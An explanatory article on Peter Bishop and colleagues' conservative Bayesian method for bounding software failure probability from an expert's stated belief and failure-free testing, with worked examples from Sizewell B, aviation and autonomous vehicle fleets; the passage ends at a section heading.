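# Peter Bishop and colleagues' formalism for conservative claims about software dependability

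## The question: when can an uncertain failure probability be treated as certain?

The formalism for conservative claims turns an expert's partial confidence in a software system's failure probability into one cautious figure that other engineers can use as if it were certain. The analyst takes one belief that the expert is willing to state, finds the most pessimistic full set of beliefs that agrees with it, and works out what someone with those beliefs should conclude after a run of tests without failures. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo and David Wright set out the method in 2011 in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. All five worked at the Centre for Software Reliability at City University, London, and Bishop and Bloomfield also belonged to Adelard, a consultancy on safety-critical systems. The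 approach later became known as conservative Bayesian inference.

The question arises in dependability cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is reliable or safe enough. The best-known kind is the safety case. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, treat a safety case as specific to an application and its environment, so a program with an adequate case in one plant may have none in another. Where software is only one part of the plant, the case for the whole plant needs a figure for how often the software will fail.

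### Why software that always fails the same way has a failure probability

If a program gives a wrong output for one exact combination of inputs and timings, it will do so again whenever that combination recurs, until someone removes the fault. Engineers call such failures systematic, and Bishop and colleagues recall discussions, some thirty years before they wrote, in which software experts concluded from this that a "reliability" for software was meaningless. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, traces the confusion to the word "systematic", which describes how a fault turns into a failure but not when failures occur in use, since that depends on which inputs arrive.

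For software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, a demand is a set of circumstances, reported by sensors, in which the reactor must shut down and stay safe. Nobody knows whether the next demand will be a burst pipe or something else, or how large the break will be and where. Nor does anyone know which untried demands would make the software fail, since anyone who knew would fix the fault. Suppose the software fails only on one rare kind of pipe break, which makes up 2 in every 10,000 demands. Its probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is then 0.0002, even though it always responds to a particular demand in the same way. If the same program ran at a plant where that break made up 20 in every 10,000 demands, its pfd would be 0.002.

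An official study group on computers in nuclear safety, which Littlewood chaired, identified another source of uncertainty. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), points out that designers sometimes rule out conditions that later occur. The Ariane 5 rocket failed after software reused from Ariane 4 met launch conditions it was never designed for.

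All of this is uncertainty about the world, which statisticians call aleatory, and the pfd measures it. But nobody knows the value of the pfd, and that uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it concerns the assessor's knowledge. With unlimited representative tests and a faultless way of judging each result, an assessor could estimate the pfd as precisely as desired, which would reduce the epistemic uncertainty toward zero but leave the aleatory uncertainty. Even an assessor who knew that the pfd was 0.0002 could not say whether the software would fail on the next demand.

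Bishop and colleagues think software engineers had neglected epistemic uncertainty. They express it by treating the unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd) as a random variable P. An expert's confidence in the claim that the pfd is no greater than y is the probability 1 − x that the expert gives to P ≤ y, and the expert's doubt is x. The prior is the expert's probability distribution for P before seeing test results. Bayes' theorem reweights each value of P by how probable the results would be if that value were true, which gives the posterior.

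### What 4,602 demands without failure establish

In the paper's opening example, software handles 4,602 test demands without a failure. The tester may then claim with 99% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻³, or one failure in a thousand demands.

Software with pfd p gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were exactly 0.001, the chance of a run without failures would be 0.999ⁿ, which first drops below 0.01 at n = 4,603. This classical calculation describes how rarely the testing procedure would mislead its users, but it doesn't give the probability that this particular program has a low pfd.

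Such a probability requires a prior. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, use the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1. After n demands without failure, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that the pfd exceeds 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹. The exponent is one higher than in the classical method, so in general this method needs exactly one fewer failure-free demand, which here means 4,602 instead of 4,603.

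The uniform prior is convenient but an odd belief to hold about carefully engineered software. Before any testing, it implies even odds that the program fails on more than half its demands, and only 0.1% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻³. Littlewood and Wright chose it to represent ignorance, because people's real prior beliefs are hard to elicit and express as a distribution.

The 99% also rests on conditions that the tester has to take on trust.

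- The test demands must be representative, each selected with the probability it would have in operation. Realistic inputs are not sufficient for this, as May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, stress: their frequencies have to match operation too.
- The check on each result, which testers call the oracle, must be perfect. It reports a failure when there is one and at no other time.
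- One demand must not affect the next. For a reactor this is fairly plausible, since demands come far apart and operators normally reset the protection system after each shutdown.

The first condition can matter greatly. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example of a plan with 3,000 tests over five classes of demand. Only six of the tests are on a class that the planners expect to make up 0.2% of demands. If they are right and no test fails, the results support a pfd bound of about 0.001 at 95% confidence. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to about 0.04, roughly forty times higher.

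So a careful assessor who has seen 4,602 demands without a failure will be less than 99% confident, though how much less is a matter of judgement. More tests reduce the doubt that comes from having seen too few demands, but not the doubt about whether they were the right demands. Bishop and colleagues concede that this second doubt is usually harder to quantify and likely to need an expert's opinion, which is one reason they base the rest of their analysis on what experts believe.

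### Sizewell B

The practical problem came from the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. According to The Independent, it was the first reactor in the country with a computerised primary safety system. In a 1989 parliamentary answer (Hansard), the government described a computer-based primary system designed to protect against all faults and a secondary system without computers for the more likely ones. Either could shut the reactor down. The primary system's program ran to 100,000 lines. The Independent reported that the British Computer Society had told the regulator in an open letter that having to depend on every item in a program that long was unsatisfactory.

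The original requirement for the primary system was a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the regulator, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, had judged in 1991 that a figure of that order could be accepted for software only if it fully met a demanding special procedure, and that demonstrating 10⁻⁵ was not practicable. The evidence for Sizewell B included the quality of the development process, testing, and static analysis (examining the code without running it), but the industry's experts could not agree that it supported 10⁻⁴ with enough confidence.

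A review of the wider safety case resolved the difficulty by finding that 10⁻³ would be enough for the software, partly because the simpler secondary system could support a stronger claim, which the study group's report puts at 10⁻⁴. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence. The primary system's software went through extensive statistical testing only after licensing. The tests used 5,000 simulated demands, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, and the results supported 10⁻³ at high confidence. Littlewood and Wright describe a test of the same size and target, which a utility ran voluntarily, independently of the licensing process, at a reactor they do not name.

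Such testing was practical for a failure probability of 10⁻³ but much less so for lower ones. Each simulated demand at Sizewell B took about five minutes, so 4,600 of them take about 16 days of continuous running. Reaching the same confidence in 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000 demands, or more than five months.

Later tests bore out the figure of 10⁻³, but it remained unclear how anyone had used it. The assessors, including the regulator, had agreed that the software met that figure. Others wanted statistical testing before licensing. They expected the testing to justify more confidence in the figure, but not to support a better one. Littlewood and colleagues report that there seemed to be no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

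Bishop and colleagues ask several questions about this that nobody involved could clearly answer. How confident were the assessors in 10⁻³, and how confident did the regulator have to be to sign it off? How far short did confidence in 10⁻⁴ fall? Did "sufficiently confident" mean that engineers could use the number as if it were true? If it meant something like 99% confident, what about the remaining 1% chance that the system was worse than claimed?

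IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, sets bands of failure probability and calls for more evidence in the stricter ones, but it gives no guidance on how confident anyone should be that a system falls in its band. During the study group's discussions, someone suggested the principle "as confident as reasonably practicable" to complement the British rule that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable". Nobody had adopted it when the 2011 paper went to press.

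### From a strong claim to a figure without doubt

At one stage of the Sizewell B discussions, the argument seems to have been roughly that, given reasonable confidence in a pfd better than 10⁻⁴, a claim of only 10⁻³ was cautious enough to treat as the true value in the calculations for the plant. Bishop and colleagues set out to test this argument. In their version, which has a wider margin, an engineer who is 99% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁵ concludes that it is reasonable to be 100% confident that it is below 10⁻³.

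This is better than the cruder habit that Littlewood and Wright had criticised fourteen years earlier. They suspected that people who reached 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻³ then simply used 10⁻³. They called this "dangerously misleading" because it ignores the remaining 1% chance that the probability is higher. The engineer in the newer version at least allows for doubt by making a claim 100 times weaker than the evidence supports at that confidence. This is attractive because, as evidence supports ever stronger claims, it seems that the modest claim must at some point become safe to treat as true.

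Whether a factor of 100 is a reasonable margin depends on how high the pfd might be if it is not 10⁻⁵, which the engineer has not mentioned. A plant calculation uses the probability that the software fails on a randomly chosen demand. For someone unsure of the pfd, this is the average of the possible pfds, weighted by how strongly they believe each one. Suppose two experts each put 99% of their belief on a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁵, so both truthfully report 99% confidence in that figure. If the first puts the other 1% on a pfd of 0.01, the average is about 0.00011, and 10⁻³ is a cautious figure. If the second puts it on a pfd of 0.5, the average is about 0.005, five times worse than the figure the engineer proposed to treat as certain.

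An expert with a complete prior could answer the question by computing the average pfd. Under the uniform prior, for instance, 4,602 demands without a failure reduce the average to 1/4,604, or about 0.0002. But a complete prior requires a value of the doubt x for every possible claim y, and experts find it hard to give even one or two such pairs. Full distributions can also be difficult or even impossible to carry through the calculations in a plant's safety case, which combines claims about many subsystems. Single numbers are easy to combine. For example, if a fault that calls for shutdown arises once in a hundred years and the protection system has a pfd of 10⁻³, the plant faces an unprotected fault about once in 100,000 years.

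A single figure per subsystem is therefore appealing, provided it errs on the safe side. Sizewell B made the idea look feasible, because its targets were modest compared with, for example, the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that regulators require of some flight-critical aircraft systems. Bishop and colleagues therefore assume an expert who gives a single pair (y, x), with Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x, and says nothing about how belief is distributed on either side of y.

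## The worst-case bound from one stated belief, before and after testing

Many priors are consistent with the single statement that Prob(P ≤ y) = 1 − x, and they have different average pfds. Bishop and colleagues look for the prior with the largest average, because that average is safe to use whatever else the expert believes.

The plant calculation requires the average pfd, E(P). If f(p) is the density of the prior, E(P) is the integral of p f(p) from 0 to 1. It accounts for uncertainty about both which demand comes next and the value of the pfd.

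### The bound before any tests

To make the average as large as possible, push all the belief as far up as the expert's statement allows. The share 1 − x that lies at or below y can go no higher than y, so it adds at most (1 − x)y. The share x that lies above y can go all the way to 1, which means a program that fails on every demand, so it adds at most x. The largest possible average is therefore

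(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

The engineer who was 99% confident in a pfd below 10⁻⁵ wanted to use 10⁻³ as if it were certain, but that belief alone doesn't justify the figure. With x = 0.01 and y = 0.00001, the bound is about 0.01001, roughly ten times the engineer's 10⁻³, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

Bishop and colleagues calculate that an expert who claims a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴ must be 99.91% confident in that claim for 10⁻³ to be a safe bound. A stronger claim barely lowers the required confidence, which is 99.901% for a claim of 10⁻⁵ and 99.9% for a claim that the program is perfect. The doubt x sets a floor on the bound because a 1% chance that the program always fails already gives a 1% chance of failure on the next demand, however good the program is otherwise.

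Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had published this bound and the same example four years earlier. They point out that a requirement of 10⁻⁵ would need more than 99.999% confidence, and that real experts are unlikely to express such confidence and nobody would believe them if they did. They also ran a small experiment in which twelve experts judged a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three of them strongly doubted it. The main group was about 90% confident that the pfd was below 0.01, which gives a bound of 0.109, or about one failure in nine demands.

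A program that fails every time may seem too extreme to allow for. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder rule, in which the expert is sure of not being wrong by more than a factor of 100, but they think it is harder to defend. The engineer would also be assuming the conclusion, since anyone sure that the pfd is at most 100 times 10⁻⁵ is already certain that it is at most 10⁻³.

### Where the doubt goes after a success

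Bishop and colleagues call the result without tests disappointing and unlikely to be of practical interest. A single successful test improves it a good deal, because a program that always fails could not have passed. If the doubtful share of belief were assigned to a failure probability of 1, Bayes' theorem would now remove it, and the average failure probability would drop to y.

After testing, the doubt raises the average pfd most when it is placed at some pfd z below 1. If z is too high, the program would probably have failed the tests, and if z is too low, it hardly raises the average. A program with pfd z has a chance 1 − z of passing one test and a chance z of failing the next, so after one success the doubt's contribution to the average is roughly proportional to z(1 − z), which is largest when z is one half.

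After n failure-free demands, Bayes' theorem multiplies the belief at y by (1 − y)ⁿ and the belief at z by (1 − z)ⁿ. The posterior average is then

h = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx].

The plug-in value is the largest h that any choice of z can give. One way to find it is to notice that a prior has a posterior average of at least h exactly when its prior average of (P − h)(1 − P)ⁿ is at least zero. Each possible pfd p therefore has a score, (p − h)(1 − p)ⁿ, which rises to a single peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at

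z = (1 + nh)/(n + 1).

The worst case puts the doubtful belief at this peak. The confident belief would do more harm there too, but it cannot go above y, and the peak is always above y because h is never less than y. The confident belief therefore stays at y, as before the tests.

Bishop and colleagues write the condition as an equation in z alone:

(1 − z)ⁿ⁺¹x / [(n + 1)z − ny − 1] = (1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x).

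Substituting the formula for h turns one version into the other. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general problem in which the expert states several beliefs. When no test has failed, their solution puts each share of belief as close to a single point as its range allows. For a question about one future demand, that point is the z given here.

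Since h and z depend on each other, the practical method is to guess h, compute z, compute a new h and repeat. With y = 0.0005, x = 0.01 and one success, a first guess of h = 0 gives z = 0.5 and then h = 0.003011. Further rounds leave those digits unchanged.

Because z depends on n, the worst-case prior after 50 demands differs from the one after 1,000, whereas people normally settle a prior before they see any data. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe the same dependence in Bayesian sensitivity analysis generally, where analysts compute the bounds after seeing the data. The guarantee still holds here because, for the observed results, h is the largest average allowed by any prior that agrees with the stated belief, including the expert's own prior, if there is one.

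### Why two points are enough

Bishop and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the worst prior still has only two points after testing. Their proof, in an appendix to the 2011 paper, uses a different method from the score.

Write Q = 1 − P for the chance of success on one demand. The posterior average pfd is then

1 − E(Qⁿ⁺¹)/E(Qⁿ),

where the fraction is the chance of n + 1 successes in a row divided by the chance of n. Now take the part of the prior at or below y and replace all its values of Q with a single value q, chosen so that qⁿ⁺¹ equals the average of Qⁿ⁺¹ over that part. This leaves the top of the fraction unchanged.

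By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so qⁿ is at least the average of Qⁿ. The denominator therefore does not shrink, which means that the fraction falls or stays the same and the posterior average pfd rises or stays the same. The same replacement works for the part of the prior above y. So for any prior the expert holds, some two-point prior is consistent with the stated belief and gives a posterior average pfd at least as high.

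### How quickly testing lowers the bound

Bishop and colleagues calculate plug-in values for a claim of y = 0.0005 at three levels of prior confidence. The last column gives the position of the doubtful belief for the expert who is 99% confident, which follows from the condition for z.

| Failure-free demands | h at 90% confidence | h at 95% | h at 99% | z at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10045 | 0.050475 | 0.010495 | 1 |
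| 1 | 0.026821 | 0.013316 | 0.003011 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.004235 | 0.002307 | 0.000852 | 0.092 |
| 50 | 0.001278 | 0.000876 | 0.000573 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.000891 | 0.000689 | 0.000537 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.000539 | 0.000519 | 0.000504 | 0.0015 |

At 99% confidence, one success cuts the plug-in value from 0.010495 to 0.003011. After 50 successes it is 0.000573, only 15% above the original claim, and another 950 reduce it to 0.000504.

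A simple approximation explains the pattern. Bishop and colleagues do not give it, but it follows from their formula. The excess of h over y is the distance z − y multiplied by the posterior belief at z. When x is small, that belief is about x/(1 − x) times [(1 − z)/(1 − y)]ⁿ. The product is largest when z is about 1/(n + 1) above y, and there the power is close to 1/e, or 0.37, unless n is very small. So

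h ≈ y + x/[e(n + 1)(1 − x)].

For x = 0.01 (99% confidence), the excess is about 0.0037/(n + 1). It falls below a tenth of y (0.00005) after about 74 failure-free demands. An expert who starts with 90% confidence needs nearly 800 to reach the same level.

The claim y has almost no effect on the excess. By the exact formula, the engineer with 99% confidence in 10⁻⁵ can use 10⁻³ as a bound after four failure-free demands, whereas a tester starting from a uniform prior needs 4,602 for 99% confidence in 10⁻³. The engineer's bound depends mostly on prior confidence, because four failure-free demands do little more than make it unlikely that the program fails very often. Such a short test could hardly show that the confidence was misplaced, since a program with a pfd of 0.01, a thousand times worse than claimed, would pass it 96% of the time. An assessor who receives a figure like this should therefore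 spend more effort on where the 99% came from than on the tests.

Longer testing makes up for misjudged doubt. Suppose an expert claims 99% confidence in 0.0005 when the evidence warrants only 90%. After 50 demands, the plug-in value should be 0.001278, but the expert's claim gives 0.000573, which is less than half that. After 1,000 demands, the mistake hardly matters, since the value should be 0.000539 and the expert's claim gives 0.000504.

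### The ceiling at y

h never falls below y, however long testing continues, because the worst-case prior has no belief below y for the evidence to strengthen. Testing shifts belief from z to y, and z moves down toward y.

With enough testing this becomes hard to accept. After 100,000 failure-free demands, the expert in the example still has a plug-in value just above 0.0005, while the uniform prior would give an average pfd of about 0.00001. A program with a pfd as high as the expert's value would have about 2 chances in 10²² of completing that many demands without failure. Owhadi and Scovel attribute what they call brittleness partly to the possibility that the observed data may be extremely improbable under a prior that the analysis permits.

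Bishop and colleagues object to the ceiling themselves. They expect that most real experts, shown enough failure-free operation, would come to believe that the pfd was below any given figure. An expert who declined to describe the range between 0 and y in detail would probably still agree that no part of it was impossible. They concede that placing all the confident belief exactly at y is too conservative to represent such an expert's views. It also limits the method in practice, because no number of tests can provide a figure better than y for a plant that needs one.

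Their remedy is to ask for a second belief, about a smaller pfd, which lowers the ceiling to that smaller value. They give no numbers, so the figures here are calculated with the same worst-case method. Suppose the expert who is 99% confident that the pfd is no greater than 0.0005 is also 10% confident that it is no greater than 0.0001. The plug-in value then reaches 0.0002 after about 11,000 failure-free demands. If the second confidence is only 1%, reaching 0.0002 takes about 26,000 failure-free demands.

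So the length of the test depends heavily on a number that the expert may have little basis for choosing. Bishop and colleagues note that experts have a poor record of judging the far ends of a distribution, and people misjudge much less extreme probabilities too. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts each gave a range for four quantities and were meant to be 75% sure of each range. On average, their ranges contained 1.82 of the four outcomes, compared with the three expected from well-calibrated experts. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of clinicians and policy experts, used 80% ranges because these typically show less overconfidence.

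Extreme judgements are also harder to correct. Checking whether claims made with 99% confidence are wrong one time in a hundred requires the outcomes of several hundred such claims, which few safety experts will ever have. Bishop and colleagues think an expert would be more comfortable giving a probability α that the software is fault-free. Using that probability also removes the ceiling.

### The older study of sets of priors

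Bishop and colleagues knew of no earlier treatment of their problem in software engineering, but statisticians had worked with sets of priors for decades. In *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Berger defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The prior is the input that is most often questioned.

One standard choice is the set of all priors that give stated probabilities to stated ranges, and the pair (y, x) defines a simple set of this kind. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, considers such sets natural for drawing out an expert's beliefs but warns that they allow "very wild priors". One example is a prior under which the pfd must be either 0.0005 or 0.0015. Salako and Muhammad, who connect the two literatures, reply in effect that nobody has to believe such a prior. The assessor's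 belief is the stated pair, and the two-point prior is used only to find the worst answer consistent with it.

Conservative Bayesian inference shares much of its mathematics with robust analysis. Salako and Muhammad compare the step that reduces each range to a single point with a theorem that Moreno and Cano published in 1991. In a robust analysis, analysts find both the highest and the lowest posterior values and use the gap between them to measure how much the choice of prior matters, whereas in conservative Bayesian inference they report only the unfavourable value and judge whether it is acceptable.

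With 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most 0.0005, and 1,000 failure-free demands, the posterior average can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.000504. It is 0 if the prior assigns 99% probability to a perfect program and 1% to a program that always fails, because the first success rules out the failing program. An assessor who needs 10⁻³ has no reason to ask the expert for more detail, since even the top of the range meets that requirement. A statistician studying sensitivity would conclude that the prior still matters a great deal, and might ask the expert to say more.

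## Possibly fault-free software and claims about very rare failures

Bishop and colleagues remove the limit at y by letting the expert assign a probability α that the software is fault-free. Fault-free software has no design fault that could cause a relevant failure, so its pfd is exactly 0 and it passes every test. For safety-critical software, *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) counts only faults that would violate a safety requirement in the intended use, so a program that formats its maintenance log badly could still count as fault-free.

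### Belief in a pfd of exactly zero

The expert is still 1 − x confident that the pfd is no greater than y, but now splits that confidence between a probability α that the pfd is exactly 0 and a probability 1 − x − α that it is above 0 but no greater than y.

Without tests, this makes little difference. The largest possible average pfd becomes x + (1 − x − α)y, which for x = 0.01, y = 0.0005 and α = 0.5 is 0.010245, compared with 0.010495 when α is 0. After n failure-free demands, Bishop and colleagues give the plug-in value as the largest value, over all choices of z, of

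h = [y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x − α) + (1 − z)ⁿx + α].

The new term α appears only in the denominator because a pfd of 0 adds nothing to the average. Each successful test shrinks the other terms but leaves α unchanged, so h falls toward 0 with enough tests.

Bishop and colleagues calculate these plug-in values for an expert who is 99% confident in 0.0005:

| Failure-free demands | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
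|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010495 | 0.010445 | 0.010245 | 0.010045 |
| 10 | 0.000852 | 0.000802 | 0.000599 | 0.000398 |
| 100 | 0.000537 | 0.000484 | 0.000278 | 0.000080 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 | 0.000423 | 0.000189 | 0.000032 |

The expert has the same confidence in the original claim in every column, but after 1,000 demands, the plug-in value with α = 0.9 is about one-thirteenth of the value with α = 0.1.

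Two figures in the last row are slightly too low. Recalculating them from the formula gives 0.000426 for α = 0.1 and 0.000190 for α = 0.5. The paper's own results for α = 0.5 and 1,000 demands are inconsistent, since it lists 0.000186 at 90% confidence and 0.000189 at 99%, and a less confident expert cannot have a lower worst case.

An expert who assigns a probability to software being fault-free needs different evidence from one who claims a tiny pfd. Bishop and colleagues imagine the first expert reasoning that the system has a very simple function and a simple design, and that formal verification (mathematical proof about the program) supports its correctness, so the developers may have got it completely right. The second expert believes the system is too complex to be correct but will fail extremely rarely.

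The second belief is harder to support because faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. So even an exact count of the remaining faults would not give a pfd. An argument that there are no faults doesn't need these rates. It also holds for another plant with the same range of demands and required responses, even if some demands are more common there.

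### An error in the formula for long tests

The formula in the repository version of the 2011 paper always places the belief between 0 and y at y. This placement is the worst case for every figure in the table, but not for much longer tests.

The worst case puts belief as close as it can to the peak of the score (p − h)(1 − p)ⁿ, at (1 + nh)/(n + 1). Without α, this peak is always above y. With α, h can fall below y, and eventually the peak does too. This happens once

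n(y − h) > 1 − y.

From then on, the worst case puts the belief below y, because a program as bad as y would probably have failed by now. For y = 0.0005, the formula is safe up to 1,999 demands whatever the value of α. It stops being safe after about 2,080 demands if α is 0.9, 2,560 if α is 0.5 and 4,200 if α is 0.1.

Suppose α = 0.5 and x = 0.01, and the software handles 10,000 demands without a failure. If the remaining confident belief is placed at y, the formula gives a plug-in value of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. But the expert's statements are also consistent with placing that belief at a pfd of about 0.00013. A program with that pfd has a 28% chance of passing all the tests, compared with 0.7% for a program with pfd y. The posterior average is then about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, eight times the supposed worst case.

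The general solution that Salako and Muhammad published in 2025 handles this correctly. It leaves the probability α at 0 and, when the peak is below y, puts the rest of the confident belief at the peak and the doubt at y. The proof in the appendix to the 2011 paper does not contradict this, because it covers only the case without α and leaves the position of the lower point to be found by optimisation, with a note that this point may differ from y.

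The formula's plug-in value eventually falls exponentially, but the true worst case falls only in proportion to 1/n. With α = 0.5 and no other stated belief, the worst case is about 0.28/n, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000 demands. This is almost the same as the figure for the expert who also claimed 99% confidence in 0.0005, so that claim adds very little after this many demands.

### Why testing cannot show 10⁻⁹

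Civil aviation rules, which are some of the most demanding, require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, estimate that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which requires a failure rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. This rate is not absurdly strict, since Littlewood and Strigini calculate that it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from one system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems.

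But no feasible test can demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, and sees t₀ hours without a failure, should give a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to another t hours without one. The chance of another t₀ hours without a failure is therefore one half. An even chance of 10⁹ more hours without a failure would require 10⁹ failure-free hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would take more than a century.

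Belief that the software may be fault-free reduces the number of failure-free demands needed, but the number remains impractically large. If each flight hour counts as a demand, an assessor who gives fault-freeness a probability of α = 0.5 needs about 280 million failure-free hours for a plug-in value of 10⁻⁹. Even with α = 0.9, the assessor needs about 39 million.

Western aviation regulators avoid the problem by not asking for a probabilistic demonstration for design faults, and instead accept evidence that the developers followed recognised good practice. Strigini and Povyakalo object that there is no scientific basis for inferring from precautions that a failure rate is below a particular threshold. They would use the same evidence to support a probability that the software has no faults.

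### Asking about a limited future

Strigini and Povyakalo also replace the pfd with the survival probability, which is the chance of no failure over the next m demands after n demands without failure.

This probability is at least α, however large m is, because fault-free software never fails. Suppose a system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure that it will never fail, an assessor would ordinarily have to show a pfd of about 10⁻⁵, but a 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance.

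They argue that 90% confidence in the absence of catastrophic faults would by itself satisfy the aviation requirement. They doubt that the public would accept this if the remaining 10% might mean a 1% chance of disaster on every flight, so they also want evidence from operation. That evidence only has to rule out high failure rates, which is far easier than showing a rate as low as 10⁻⁹.

To combine the two, they need only α. They leave the rest of the prior unstated and prove that the worst case puts all of it at a single pfd q. The survival probability is then

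[α + (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [α + (1 − α)(1 − q)ⁿ].

As with z in the earlier bound, the worst q is neither very high nor very low.

If α = 0.5 and the future is as long as the past (m = n), the expression becomes (1 + s²)/(1 + s), where s = (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that a faulty program passes the tests. Its minimum is 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, at s = √2 − 1. An assessor who thinks the software is as likely as not to be faulty can therefore be at least about 83% confident that it will run without failure for as long again. With α = 0.9, the minimum is about 97%.

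The worst-case chance of surviving future demands falls toward α as the number of those demands grows relative to the number of past tests. It is higher when there are fewer future demands than past tests. For example, with α = 0.5 and 1,000 failure-free tests, the chance of surviving 100 more demands is at least 97%.

Strigini and Povyakalo compare this with a uniform prior for the pfd of faulty software. For α = 0.5 and 1,000 clean demands, the uniform prior gives a 99.95% chance of surviving another 1,000, although it looks more cautious because it is so pessimistic before testing. Under this prior, most faulty programs are so bad that a few tests will expose them, and the moderately faulty ones that could pass have very little probability.

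### Widening operation in stages

A guarantee over a limited future is useful if the operator can collect more evidence before it runs out. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, apply this to fleets of autonomous vehicles. An operator starts with a few vehicles and expands only as far as the clean record allows. They calculate the prior probability of fault-freeness that the operator needs:

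| Future operation, as a multiple of past clean operation | α for 90% confidence | α for 95% | α for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With α = 0.92, failure-free operation supports 95% confidence that there will be no failures in about five times as much future operation. For a hundred times as much, the required α is almost equal to the confidence wanted, so nearly all the assurance must come from the operator's initial belief.

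The multiples refer to amounts of operation, such as vehicle-months, which a growing fleet accumulates faster. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the elapsed time. Adding five times the operation already completed brings the total to six times that amount, which takes √6 times as long to reach. The period that the record covers, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini call the confidence horizon, is therefore √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times the elapsed calendar time, compared with five times for a fleet of constant size. At any constant production rate, a year of clean operation covers roughly the next year and five months.

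Expanding a fleet abruptly can sharply shorten the horizon. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which supports another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for the same five vehicles. If the manufacturer instead begins adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months, then lengthens again as the larger fleet builds up its own record. If the manufacturer adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about fifteen months.

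These examples suit vehicles with limited tasks in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini do not expect anyone to have much confidence that the driving functions of an ordinary road car are fault-free. Those functions are complex and rely heavily on machine learning, which undermines the established methods for checking software against its requirements. Manufacturers add safety monitors that detect danger and can apply the brakes. In a factory, such a monitor might be simple enough to justify a high α, but dangerous situations in traffic can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect.

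For the first road tests they suggest a weaker belief, for example 80% confidence that the car causes no more than one accident in 10⁸ kilometres. Over 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month, such a car has at most about a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to treat as zero. One accident-free month with one car then supports about three more vehicle-months at 90% confidence. This works only for early operation, because over longer periods the small accident rate matters and the ceiling applies again.

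The calculation also assumes that the pfd stays the same, but developers often update the software in road cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later extensions that allow evidence from the old version to be used for the new one if there are grounds for believing that the new version is an improvement.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same argument to explain how regulators can reasonably certify airliners that nobody could test for 10⁹ hours. An assessor who is 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, and sees n hours without a failure, can expect another 10n hours without one. They suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough initially, because the first few aircraft need assurance for only the first few months. If no failures occur, five tenfold extensions take the total past a billion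 hours. In their 2025 revision, they apply this mainly to conventional systems such as flight control, which their developers understand almost completely, and leave AI and machine learning to other papers.

### What could justify α

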